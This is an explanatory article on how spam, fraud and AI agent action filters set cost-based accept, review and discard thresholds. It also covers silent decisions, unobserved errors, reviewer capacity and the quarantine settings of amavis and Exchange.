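# Automatic thresholds and unseen decisions: how filters and AI agents sort, act and keep records

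## How automated filters sort items into accept, review and discard

An automated filter is a program that decides what happens to items, such as emails, card payments or bank transfers, when there are too many for people to read. It gives each item a numerical score for how likely it is to be bad and compares the score with one or more thresholds, the points at which the item's treatment changes. Most items pass, some go to a further check, and the filter blocks the rest. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks using software tools, are now controlled in a similar way. Most of an agent's actions run at once, a program checks some of them, and a few wait for a person. Since hardly anyone watches these decisions as they happen, the chance of discovering a mistake depends on what the system recorded and whom it notified.

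### An email that scores 7

Spam scores are often sums of points. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, tests each message against a list of rules and adds up the points of the rules that apply, according to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*. If a score is calibrated, it matches real frequencies, so about 90% of items scored 0.9 are bad. A sum of points isn't guaranteed to be calibrated, and a score of 7 doesn't mean that an email has a 70% chance of being spam.

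The thresholds determine what happens next. Forcepoint's *Spam Options*, a help page for a commercial mail filter, lists default rules that quarantine messages scoring above 6 and discard those scoring above 15. The service therefore quarantines a message that scores 7, holding it for up to 30 days so that someone can inspect and release it. It sends no notification, so a recipient who neither requests nor regularly receives a report of blocked mail may never learn that the message existed, even if it was a job offer.

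The service writes an entry in its log, the stored record of what a system decided, when, and why. According to Forcepoint's *Understanding your results*, the entry lists the sender, recipient, subject, time and score, the issue the filter found and the action it took. If nobody releases the message within 30 days, the service deletes it, and an administrator who later searches for it finds only the log entry.

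Another system might treat a score of 7 differently. Microsoft's Exchange server, whose scale stops at 9, by default rejects a message scoring 7 and notifies the sending system, according to Microsoft's *Exchange spam confidence level (SCL) thresholds*. SpamAssassin's default threshold is 5, but its documentation suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider, which would let a message scoring 7 reach customers' inboxes. These scales are not comparable, and the operator can change the thresholds on any of them.

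### Three bands and two kinds of error

Two thresholds divide the range of scores into accept, review and discard bands. The system automatically lets through items in the accept band, sends those in the review band to a further check, and automatically blocks those in the discard band. Quarantine works as a review band if somebody goes through the held messages; otherwise, it discards them after a month.

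A filter produces a false positive when it treats a good item as bad, and a false negative when it treats a bad item as good. For an agent, a false positive is a harmless action that the system blocks, and a false negative is a harmful action that it allows. *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (Graham-Cumming, 2005) gives the usual way to measure these errors for mail, as the share of legitimate messages that the filter blocks and the share of spam that it lets through.

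With a single threshold, an operator can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Some legitimate mail scores as more spam-like than some spam, so no threshold separates the two completely. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also more legitimate mail. *Spam filter analysis* points out that a filter can avoid every false negative by blocking all mail, or every false positive by blocking none.

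jmason.ie's *On the effects of lowering your SpamAssassin threshold* (2008), a post by one of the filter's developers, puts numbers on the trade. At the default threshold of 5, SpamAssassin blocked 0.06% of legitimate messages in tests and missed 1.49% of spam. At 4 the figures were 0.15% and 0.91%, and at 3 they were 0.43% and 0.26%. Moving from 5 to 3 therefore removes most of the missed spam and multiplies the lost legitimate mail by about seven. The developers chose the lopsided default on purpose, because they consider a lost message much more dangerous than a missed spam. These rates are old, and they assume a filter that has already learned from its users' mail. SpamAssassin's *stats-set1*, a results file in the 4.0.2 release, covers a configuration without the learned part and shows 2.75% of legitimate mail blocked and 13.9% of spam missed at the same threshold of 5. The 2008 figures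 are good evidence for the direction of the trade and poor evidence for how often a filter errs today.

Adding a second threshold eases the trade-off, because doubtful items then go to a check that can use more than the score and need not involve a person. *Hybrid Spam Filtering for Mobile Communication* (Yoon, Kim and Huh, 2009) proposes a text-message filter that delivers clearly normal messages, deletes clear spam, and responds to anything in between by sending the sender a puzzle that people can solve and programs mostly cannot. Delivering a message directly takes two transmissions, delivering one after a solved puzzle takes four, and deleting one takes a single transmission. In the paper's simulated data, spam and normal messages overlapped across more than half of the scale, so a review band covering the overlap would require many extra checks. Real filters can separate the classes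 better. In the SpamAssassin tests, 88% of spam scored above 10, and too few legitimate messages scored that high to measure. The developer therefore files high-scoring messages in one folder and those scoring from 5 to 9 in another, where anyone looking for lost mail would start. How wide to make the review band depends on how much human or machine time the checks take.

### Four things "silent" can mean

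A silent decision is an automatic decision that a system makes without telling any affected person at the time, whether or not a log records it. In ordinary use, "silent" can refer to four separate things: whether the sender is told, whether the recipient is told, whether an operator could find the decision in a log, and whether anyone can recover the item. The answers can differ even within one product. Recipients using Forcepoint's email service can request a report of all messages processed for their address, including blocked ones, or an administrator can sign them up for it (Forcepoint, *How do I know which messages have been blocked?*). By default, however, the service keeps copies of quarantined messages only (Forcepoint, *Does the service keep a copy of my email?*).

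| | Quarantined (the 7) | Rejected | Discarded (above 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sender hear of it? | No | Yes, the sending server gets a refusal | No, the message looks delivered |
| Does the recipient hear of it? | Only through a report, on request or by subscription | Only through such a report | Only through such a report |
| Can an operator find it in a log? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can anyone get the item back? | Yes, for up to 30 days | Not from the service, but the sender can send it again | No |

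The recipient misses the message whether a filter rejects it or discards it, but after a rejection the sender knows that it failed and can telephone instead. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues therefore found it reasonable to count a blocked legitimate message as 999 times as bad as a missed spam if the filter discards blocked mail, but only 9 times as bad if it returns the message with a request to send it to another address.

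The log has a yes in every column of the table, but administrators usually search it only when somebody asks about a missing message, and recipients won't ask about a message they never knew existed.

### Why wrongly discarded items are hard to count

Cormack and Lynam observe in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* that a reader notices spam in the inbox while reading mail, but finds a legitimate message in the spam file only by looking for it. An operator who judges a filter by complaints will therefore count the spam that reaches the inbox but miss most of the legitimate messages filed as spam.

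In an example from Graham-Cumming, two filters each receive 7,000 spam messages and 3,000 legitimate ones. The lenient filter lets 70 spam messages through and blocks 3 legitimate ones. The strict filter lets no spam through but blocks 73 legitimate messages. Both classify 99.27% of the mail correctly. If users report every mistake they see but never open the quarantine, the lenient filter draws 70 complaints and the strict one draws none. An operator relying on these complaints would judge the strict filter perfect, even though it is the worse of the two because it blocks about one in 41 legitimate messages.

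Experienced engineers can mistake a lack of checking for evidence that a filter is accurate. In *The War Against Spam*, an account of Google's mail filtering, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen say that the filter's precision is demonstrated by how rarely users feel a need to check their spam folder. They later complain that many users hardly ever look in the folder to report false positives. Gmail's filter may well have been precise, but users' failure to check the folder doesn't show that it was. Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to its website, in which 52% said they checked their spam folder regularly and 12% said they never did. Visitors to a computer security site are probably more careful than most users, and even they can check only the mail that the filter kept.

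Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting, because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite into it. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024), which uses the spam folder as a standard example, the learner sees the right answer after only one of its two possible predictions. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) has the learner write a star in its history wherever the answer is missing. These missing answers do harm when a filter trains on its own record. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) warns that they can cripple methods that learn by correcting their mistakes, because such methods never see one whole class of mistakes. The 2024 paper proves that anything learnable in the easiest standard setting is still learnable with this limited feedback. But to get answers, the learner has to let items through, including some that it has reason to suspect.

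The same gap appears outside email. A lender learns who repays only among the applicants it accepted, and a court learns who reoffends only among the defendants it released. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) groups these cases under the name "selective labels". In a toy case from that paper, every accepted item turns out good whichever model the designer deploys, so the designer cannot learn what the model gets wrong from the accepted items alone. In medicine, the problem is called verification bias. Doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they send for a definitive test, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work showing that judging a model on those patients alone can substantially distort its measured performance.

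An operator can estimate how often the system was wrong by drawing an audit sample, a set of automatically decided items picked out afterwards for checking. The sample has to include discarded items, so the operator has to keep some of them for a while. Careful checking is also slow. Cormack and Lynam tested their filters on 49,086 messages that one person had received over eight months. Whenever a filter disagreed with a message's current label, the recipient judged the message again, and the researchers repeated the process until the labels stopped changing. This process would still have missed any message that every filter and the original label got wrong in the same way. Doing without a filter can also mean losing mail. The recipient had started using one after overlooking two important messages among bursts of spam.

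### Discarded items and unseen actions

Users of a mail filter see the mail it accepts but usually not the mail it discards. With an AI agent, the unseen items are mainly the accepted ones, because the agent runs a command or edits a file and goes on to the next step, and the user may look only at the finished work.

Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes how this works in the coding tool Cursor. Many commands run without individual review because they are on an approved list or run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. A checking model reviews only a small share of actions and blocks around 4% of those. The agent usually receives an explanation of the block and often finds a safer route without interrupting the user; about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. Blocked actions can therefore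 go unseen by the user too, but a mistaken block often only makes the agent take a different route. A mistaken approval is more serious because the harmful action has already run.

It is hard to say how many actions go unseen. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, the single steps in which an agent uses a piece of software, and estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. However, a person can be involved in a task without seeing each step of it. The estimates also came from Anthropic's own model, Claude, working from partial context. The study judged 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, to be irreversible.

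The four questions in the table also apply to agents, with some changes. The owner of the file, account or machine that the agent acts on takes the place of the sender, and the agent's user takes the place of the recipient. The question about logs stays the same. The question about recovery changes most, because quarantine holds an email before anything has happened, whereas a log of an agent's actions can at best show what needs repairing. Agents have one advantage over filters, which is that people tend to discover a deleted database or a wrongly sent payment eventually, while nobody notices that a discarded email is missing.

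A system that checks an agent's actions also has less feedback to learn from. In apple tasting, accepting an item reveals whether it was good, because someone then reads the email or sees whether the loan is repaid. Allowing an agent's action reveals nothing unless someone examines the result, so the checking system may get no feedback in either its accept band or its discard band.

An agent that sorts a mailbox has both kinds of silent tier. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant can delete, archive and move messages in Outlook, mark them as junk, and create inbox rules when a user tells it to. Creating a rule is a single action, but the rule then sorts mail that arrives later. In *Blame My AI Agent*, a column on handing an inbox over to such software, Siegler (2026) expects a new excuse to become common: "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me." A log of the agent's actions can record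 that it deleted the wrong message, but there may be no action to log when it fails to mention one.

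## How costs set the thresholds

An operator who can assign a cost to each kind of mistake can calculate the thresholds instead of guessing them. Let p be the probability that an item is bad, A the cost of accepting a bad item, D the cost of discarding a good one, and R the cost of a review. Correct decisions cost nothing. For now, suppose the score is calibrated, so the operator can read p directly from it.

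A company that filters its mail might lose $10 in time and occasional harm for each spam message that reaches an employee, and $200 for each genuine message that is lost. Having someone check a doubtful message might cost $2. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to card payments or an agent's commands.

### Accept or discard

Suppose first that the filter can only accept or discard. Accepting an item costs A if it is bad, so the average cost is pA. Discarding it costs D if it is good, so the average cost is (1 − p)D. Discarding is cheaper when

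pA > (1 − p)D, or equivalently p > D/(A + D).

In the example, the threshold is 200/210, or 0.952. The filter should deliver a message that is 90% likely to be spam, because delivering it costs $9 on average and discarding it costs $20. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two errors' costs, so costs of $1 and $20 would give the same threshold as $10 and $200.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. A then stands for the extra cost of accepting a bad item compared with discarding it, and D for the extra cost of discarding a good item compared with accepting it. Elkan warns that people easily measure such costs from different starting points. In a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, the bank's cost is 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid,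 and 0 for the other two outcomes. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so the 1 is a profit the bank missed, while the 5 is money it lost. The table still gives the right threshold, which is to refuse anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of defaulting, because the difference between lending and refusing is right for each kind of applicant. However, a bank that added up the entries to report what its system had saved would get a false figure.

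### Adding a review

Now let the filter send an item to a reviewer who never makes a mistake. The review costs R whatever the item turns out to be. It is cheaper than accepting when R < pA, and cheaper than discarding when R < (1 − p)D. The operator should therefore

- accept when p is below R/A,
- discard when p is above 1 − R/D,
- review everything in between.

With the company's costs, the review band runs from 0.20 to 0.99. Each threshold depends on the cost of only one kind of mistake, so if a lost message cost $2,000 instead of $200, the discard threshold would rise to 0.999 and the accept threshold would stay at 0.20.

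The edges of the review band meet, and the band disappears, when R reaches AD/(A + D), or $9.52 in the example. At p = 0.952, accepting and discarding each cost $9.52 on average. At any other p, the cheaper of the two costs less than that, so a review is never worth more than $9.52. *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) proves that whenever there is a review band, it contains the threshold that would apply if the filter could only accept or discard. The reviewer therefore takes over some items that the filter would have delivered and some that it would have discarded.

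Researchers call this choice the reject option, because the program may leave a case undecided. It goes back to Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. In Chow's cost model, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates it, a program should abstain when the expected cost of a prediction exceeds the cost of abstaining. If both kinds of mistake cost 1 and abstaining costs t, the band of probabilities in which the program abstains runs from t to 1 − t and disappears when t reaches one half.

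Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of rejected items changes with the threshold. When an operator narrows the band slightly, the threshold gives the chance of error for the items that leave it. This would let the operator estimate the error rate of silent decisions without opening any items. If the messages a filter accepts have an average p of 0.01, for example, about one in a hundred of them is spam. But the estimate is only as accurate as the calibration, and someone has to look at the items to test that.

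Yiyu Yao and colleagues reached the same pair of thresholds from rough set theory, a mathematical treatment of categories with uncertain boundaries, and named the approach three-way decisions. In *Cost-sensitive three-way email spam filtering*, Zhou, Yao and Luo (2014) applied it to email by adding a "suspected" folder between the inbox and the spam folder. Earlier three-way filters had set the folder's limits by intuition. Zhou, Yao and Luo calculated them from costs and found that their filter classified fewer legitimate messages as spam. Part of that improvement is automatic, because a filter that can leave messages undecided makes fewer decisions that could be wrong. The benefit to users depends on whether they check the folder and how long that takes.

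### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers miss some bad messages. Suppose the reviewer recognizes every good message but lets through a share m of the bad ones. A review then costs R + mpA on average, where mpA is the expected cost of a bad message getting through. The operator should accept a message when p is below R/((1 − m)A) and discard it when p is above (D − R)/(D + mA). If the reviewer misses half of the spam, the review band shrinks from 0.20–0.99 to about 0.40–0.97.

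| Chance that the message is spam | Accept | Discard | Review without mistakes | Review that misses half the spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **$1.00** | $180.00 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| 0.30 | $3.00 | $140.00 | **$2.00** | $3.50 |
| 0.60 | $6.00 | $80.00 | **$2.00** | $5.00 |
| 0.97 | $9.70 | $6.00 | **$2.00** | $6.85 |
| 0.995 | $9.95 | **$1.00** | $2.00 | $6.98 |

The bold figures mark the cheapest choice when the reviewer makes no mistakes. With the weaker reviewer, the company should deliver the message at 0.30, discard the one at 0.97, and send only the one at 0.60 for review. Poor reviewing therefore increases silent decisions at both ends, including silent discards, even though this reviewer never rejects a genuine message. The most the company should pay for a review also halves, to $4.76.

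Throwing away a good message does so much harm that even rare mistakes of this kind matter. If the same reviewer also throws away 1% of the good messages, the accept threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.57, while the discard threshold barely moves. Most messages near the accept threshold are genuine, so a careless reviewer can do more harm there than letting the spam through would.

Research on handing decisions to human experts uses costs of the same form. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes the cost of passing an item to an expert as a fixed amount plus a penalty if the expert is wrong.

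### The price of deletion

So far, discarding has meant losing the item for good. An operator who has decided to block a message can still choose between deleting it and quarantining it. Suppose that deletion saves one cent in storage and handling, but costs $200 more than quarantine if the message was genuine. Deletion is then cheaper only when

(1 − p) × $200 < $0.01, or equivalently p > 0.99995.

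The share of deleted messages that are genuine must be below one in 20,000. Few operators could show that they meet this standard. To be 95% confident of meeting it, an operator would have to check a random sample of about 60,000 messages due for deletion and find no genuine ones.

Early research on learned spam filters used high thresholds for the same reason. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) classified a message as junk only if its estimated probability of being junk was above 99.9%, because losing a legitimate message is far worse than receiving a junk one. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) based the threshold on how many times worse it is to block a legitimate message than to let a junk one through. For filters that delete blocked mail,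 it used a ratio of 999, which gives the same threshold of 999/1,000, or 0.999. For filters that return blocked mail to the sender, it used a ratio of 9, which gives a threshold of 0.9. If the recipient doesn't mind making the sender post the message again, even a ratio of 1 and a threshold of 0.5 could be acceptable.

They then tested their filter on 1,099 messages, of which 481 were spam, and compared the cost of its mistakes with the cost of having no filter. At a ratio of 1, the best version cut the cost to about a fifth, and at a ratio of 9 to about a third. At 999, even the best version cost nearly seven times as much as no filter. It wrongly blocked only about three of the 618 legitimate messages, but each counted as 999 missed spams. Since there were only 481 spams to catch, blocking even one legitimate message outweighed the benefit of catching them all. The researchers concluded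 that such filters were practical only with a safeguard for blocked mail.

### Scores that are not probabilities

All these formulas need the probability p, but a filter supplies a score, which may not be an accurate probability. Building the costs into the filter's training examples seems to avoid this problem, but Elkan advised against relying on this approach because it has little effect on two standard families of learning methods. In the two-action case, the company would count every genuine message in its training data 20 times, since losing one is 20 times as bad as missing a spam, and then discard whatever the filter considers more likely spam than not. Elkan, who proved the general formula for this adjustment, recommends instead training on the data as they are and applying the calculated threshold to the resulting probabilities, which therefore have to be accurate.

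A filter's probabilities are often inaccurate. Sahami and colleagues said that they did not believe their own filter's probabilities were very accurate, though they judged the 99.9% threshold reasonable after looking at the values. In a test on 251 messages, 2.9% of the mail that the word-based version scored above 99.9% was legitimate, when a calibrated score would allow at most 0.1%. Adding hand-picked features, such as the type of address the sender used, removed these errors in that test, which used a collection of mostly junk mail. On a full year of one user's mail, only about 20% of which was spam, about one in 13 of the messages above the threshold was legitimate. Both test sets were small, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance.

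Naive Bayes treats each word as independent evidence, so if "free" and "money" usually appear together, the filter counts what is largely one clue as two. Elkan explains that, as a result, the scores are usually too close to 0 or 1, although they still tend to put messages in the right order. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham set a threshold of 0.9 for a filter of this general kind and remarked that its exact position hardly mattered, because few messages scored in the middle. But if the filter is overconfident, almost no messages fall in the range set aside for review, and its mistakes are among the messages that nobody reviews.

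To calibrate a score, an operator can take items whose true status is known, group them by score, and replace each score with the share of bad items in its group. In *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, Zadrozny and Elkan compared ten methods for getting better probabilities from these two kinds of classifier. Because scores usually rank items correctly, the operator can instead leave them unchanged and find by experiment which score corresponds to the intended probability. Both approaches require knowing the true status of high-scoring items, but a filter discards those items before anyone can check them.

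A filter's calibration can also become inaccurate when the proportion of bad items changes. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the probabilities if the items themselves look the same as before. Suppose half of a company's mail was spam when it calibrated its filter, and the share has since fallen to a tenth. A message that scores 0.99 now has only a 92% chance of being spam. The company should no longer discard it, even if it has no reviewers, because 0.92 is below the two-action threshold of 0.952. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) deals with the same uncertainty in medicine, where the proportion of sick patients may differ from what a diagnostic tool's developers expected. It proposes judging such tools by their average cost over a range of plausible proportions.

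*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate reject threshold for each class of item and reports better results with this method in classifying remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds can compensate for a score that is more reliable for some classes than for others, but the designer still needs labelled examples to set them.

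### Costs that differ from item to item

The company in the example charges $200 for every lost message, whether it is a newsletter or a contract. With card payments, such averaging would be a serious mistake, because the loss from fraud depends on the amount. Elkan gives an example in which approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. For a payment of x dollars, the bank should then refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

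(20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x).

The threshold is about 34% for a $20 payment, 15% for $100 and 4% for $1,000. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud, even though it is 95% likely to be legitimate. Software for such calculations is now common. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, includes a card fraud example in which the cost depends on the amount of each transaction.

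A review band also moves with the costs. Liu and colleagues calculated thresholds for eight invented oilfields, each with three choices: invest, investigate further, or stay out. At a 35% chance of oil, their thresholds lead to investing in one field, investigating another and staying out of a third. A single pair of probability thresholds would have treated all three alike. The same objection applies to using one pair of thresholds for every command an agent might run, since a 1% chance of harm is acceptable when listing some files but may not be when deleting a database.

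In practice the operator has to estimate the costs as well as the probabilities (Elkan, 2001, *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*). The cost of wrongly discarding an item is probably the hardest to estimate, because the people who bear it often don't know they have lost anything.

### Adversaries who adapt

The derivation treats p as fixed for items with a given score, but spammers and fraudsters can change it. Sahami and colleagues observed that junk mail changes over time, so users had to keep adjusting hand-written rules. They wanted filters that would relearn automatically.

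Suppose that 18% of the messages scoring just under the company's accept threshold of 0.20 are spam. Delivering them is the right choice because it costs $1.80 per message on average, while a review costs $2. Spammers then find wording that gets their messages scored in this range, adding 100 spam messages for every 100 messages that used to arrive there. The share of spam rises to 59%, and the average cost of delivering a message rises to $5.90. The threshold is now too high, even though neither it nor the scores have changed, because reviewing these messages would cost less than delivering them.

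Thieves can exploit thresholds that vary with cost. Under Elkan's figures, a $20 payment goes through unless the chance of fraud exceeds 34%, so a thief with a stolen card number does better with many small purchases than with one large one. A bank that scores each payment separately may approve a series of small payments when it would have refused the total as a single payment. Recalibrating on recent items helps if the operator finds out what the accepted items were. Mail users complain about spam, but many other systems get no such complaints, so their operators have to check a sample of the items that scored slightly too low for review.

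### Too few reviewers

The formulas assume that the operator can buy unlimited reviews at $2 each. If 300 messages a day fall into the review band and the staff can handle only 100, the other 200 have to be decided without review. The cheapest solution is to raise R in the formulas until only 100 messages are left in the band. Raising R to a notional $5, for example, shrinks the band to 0.50–0.975. A bank that limits its alerts to the number its investigators can handle is implicitly setting such a price.

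These costs also determine which messages to review first. Reviewing a message at p = 0.5 saves $3, the difference between the $5 average cost of delivering it and the $2 review fee. A review saves $7.52 at 0.952 but nothing at 0.99, where discarding the message costs no more than reviewing it. A queue that starts with the most suspicious messages in the band therefore starts with reviews that save the least.

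Reviewers also differ from one another, and a filter can take this into account. With the reject option, a program hands over any item it cannot classify with enough confidence. With learning to defer, it also estimates whether a person would do better, because handing over an item gains little if it is hard for both. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use past examples of an expert's decisions to train a classifier, which makes predictions, and a rejector, which decides when to hand over. They turn the problem into a form of cost-sensitive learning and find a consistent training objective, meaning one that leads to the best possible division of labour given enough data.

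In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues raise two practical objections to this line of work. First, most methods ignore how many cases each person can handle, so if one analyst is the best at every kind of case, they send that analyst every case. Second, training the classifier together with the component that hands cases over, as Mozannar and Sontag do, lets the classifier stay weak on the cases that go to analysts. If the analysts are off sick or overloaded, the classifier has to decide the cases it is worst at.

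The researchers, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, train the parts of their own system separately. One model estimates the probability of fraud, another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, and a solver assigns a batch of cases at once without exceeding anyone's limit. The batches matter because an analyst who can handle 600 cases a month can't handle them all on one day. The researchers tested the system on synthetic applications for bank accounts, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. A separate model raised alerts, and nine simulated analysts and one classifier shared them.

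On average, the system reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% compared with the baselines. It was significantly better than the leading earlier method in five of six scenarios, and the comparison was inconclusive in the sixth. In the scenario with the dataset's standard cost ratio and the lower alert rate, 100 alerts cost the equivalent of 4.58 missed frauds if the classifier decided them all, 4.0 if the classifier and the analysts shared them at random, and 3.4 with the new system. About half of the saving came from involving the analysts, and half from choosing who received which case. The analysts were simulated, so the result shows only that the assignment method can work when human errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. In the scenarios where false alarms cost the least, the models failed to predict which analysts would be right, even though the analysts were simulated. The experiment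 gave the classifier and each analyst roughly a tenth of the alerts, so it doesn't show how many analysts an operator should hire.

The classifier's probabilities may be too inaccurate to support precise thresholds. On average, they differed from the real frequencies by 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the scenario. The authors considered this reliable, and it probably is for assigning cases. But the company's two discard thresholds, 0.952 without reviewers and 0.99 with them, are less than four percentage points apart, and the case for deletion depended on a few thousandths of a point.

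More recent research extends learning to defer to less stable conditions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses cases where the available experts change, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work from 2025 on controlling how the workload is distributed and protecting deferral against adversaries.

Selective assignment also makes it harder to judge the reviewers. Alves and colleagues point out that if the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's record will look worse than it should. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and show whether anyone's error rate had changed since the system estimated it.

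## Email gateways: spam scores, quarantine and deletion

An email gateway checks an organization's incoming mail before passing it on to the mailboxes. The open-source gateway amavis gets a spam score for each message from SpamAssassin and compares it with up to five thresholds, which its documentation calls levels. The settings therefore show what the sender and the recipient lose as the score rises.

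### Five levels in amavis

Brown (2015), in *Spam Trapping with Amavisd*, a question to the program's mailing list, lists the values 2, 6, 6.9, 10 and 25. The configuration file *amavisd.conf* has almost the same ones. They work as follows:

- From a score of 2, amavis adds header lines that record the score. Most mail programs hide these lines.
- From 6, it also marks the message as spam, and it can put a warning in the subject line or steer the message into a separate folder. The recipient still gets the message.
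- From 6.9, the "kill level", it blocks the message, keeps a copy in quarantine and notifies the sender.
- Above 10, it stops notifying the sender.
- Above 25, it stops keeping a copy.

A separate setting determines what happens to the original message at the kill level. Amavis can bounce it, which means sending back a notice of non-delivery, or it can have the mail server reject it, discard it, or pass it on to the recipient anyway. If the operator has chosen to bounce spam, four messages with different scores end up like this:

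| Score | Does the recipient get it? | Does the sender get a notice? | Is there a copy in quarantine? | What is left if it was genuine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | No need | No | The message itself |
| 8 | No | Yes | Yes | A notice, a copy and a log entry |
| 12 | No | No | Yes | A copy and a log entry |
| 30 | No | No | No | A log entry |

As the score rises, the filter first stops sending the notice and then stops keeping the quarantined copy. Martinec writes in *amavisd-new documentation bits and pieces* that suppressing the notice makes mail "effectively lost as far as the sender and the recipient are concerned", though it does not affect quarantine. An operator could still recover the message scoring 12, but only if somebody asked about it.

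Amavis withholds the notice if a message's score is high, but also if the message came through a mailing list, if it carries a virus known for faking sender addresses, or if the operator has chosen to discard spam. Brown's configuration discarded spam, so the sender of the message scoring 8 would have heard nothing either, and the level at 10 had no effect.

A notice about real spam tends to reach a stranger, because spammers usually fake the sender's address. *amavisd.conf* treats these notices as a nuisance and adds 100 points to the score of any that amavis recognizes. If the sender's address looks credible, the same file raises the limit for notices from 10 to 18. An example in the amavisd-new documentation sets the limit at 15 for mail from the organization's own network. The limit therefore reflects both how likely the notice is to reach the real sender and how likely the message is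 to be spam.

Not keeping a copy presumably saves storage, but an operator can't tell from a score of 25 whether deletion is worth the risk. The line that sets the cutoff at 25 is commented out in *amavisd.conf*, so amavis keeps a copy of blocked spam at any score unless an operator enables that line.

### How the settings interact

Administrators can easily misread these settings. Brown asked the mailing list whether "quarantine is off" meant that amavis deleted the message. That depends on a separate setting for the original message. With quarantine off, a message scoring 30 is lost if the operator has chosen to bounce or discard spam. If the operator has chosen to pass spam on, the message still arrives, but amavis keeps no second copy. *amavisd.conf* lists passing spam on as the default, with three exclamation marks and the alternatives next to it.

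Eight years later, Olivier (2023), in *Clarification about qurantine vs. D_DISCARD*, asked the list nearly the same question about a configuration with levels of 2, 5, 15 and 25. Damian (2023) replied that the discard setting determines what happens to the original mail, and that other settings control the quarantine. With Olivier's levels, the messages scoring 8 and 12 both reach the recipient, marked as spam. Amavis quarantines only messages scoring from 15 to 25 and keeps no copy of those scoring higher. Senders get no notice at any score, but the doubtful messages reach the recipient, who is best able to recognize them.

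Delivering messages marked as spam only helps if the recipient sees them, and many people set their mail program to delete them. Martinec points out that nobody can then retrieve the message from quarantine, because amavis never blocked it, and that neither the sender nor the administrator hears about the deletion. The gateway's log records the message as "Passed SPAM" and the mail server treats the delivery as successful, so an administrator searching the log for a missing message would conclude that it had arrived.

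Brown wanted a simpler setup that would deliver mail scoring 4 or less, divert anything between 4 and 8, and delete the rest. This would delete messages at a score where the standard levels still keep a copy and can notify the sender.

### Releasing a message from quarantine

When amavis blocks a message, its log entry gives the location of the copy. An example from the amavisd-new documentation, shortened, looks like this:

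```
Blocked SPAM, <xxx> -> <yyy>,
  quarantine: spam/U/UM3XM3XDbN52.gz, ... Hits: 13.365
```

The entry shows the sender, the recipient, the file that holds the copy and the score. At 13.365 the message is above Brown's limit for notices, so under those settings the copy and this entry would be all that remained of it. To release it, the operator gives the file's location to a small program:

```
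amavisd-release spam/U/UM3XM3XDbN52.gz
```

Amavis then fetches the copy and hands it to the mail server without checking it again, since a second check would probably block it for the same reason. The operator cannot release a message above the quarantine limit because there is no saved copy.

Recipients can't normally do this themselves. The amavisd-new documentation advises against giving them direct access to quarantined files, because someone would first have to edit the headers to protect the sender's privacy. It recommends delivering suspicious mail to a spam folder instead, where recipients can review it. Its example sends messages scoring from 6.7 to 15 to that folder and discards those scoring higher.

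### Exchange removes the copy first

Microsoft's Exchange Server can apply four thresholds to a message's spam score. Microsoft's *Spam Confidence Level Threshold* gives an example with the junk-folder threshold at 4, quarantine at 6, rejection at 7 and deletion at 8. A message scoring 5 goes to the recipient's junk folder, and one scoring 6 goes to a quarantine mailbox that administrators are supposed to review. Exchange rejects a message scoring 7 and notifies the sending system. It deletes a message scoring 8 or 9 without notifying anyone. The junk-folder threshold applies only to scores above it, so a message scoring 4 stays in the inbox. The other three thresholds also apply to scores equal to them.

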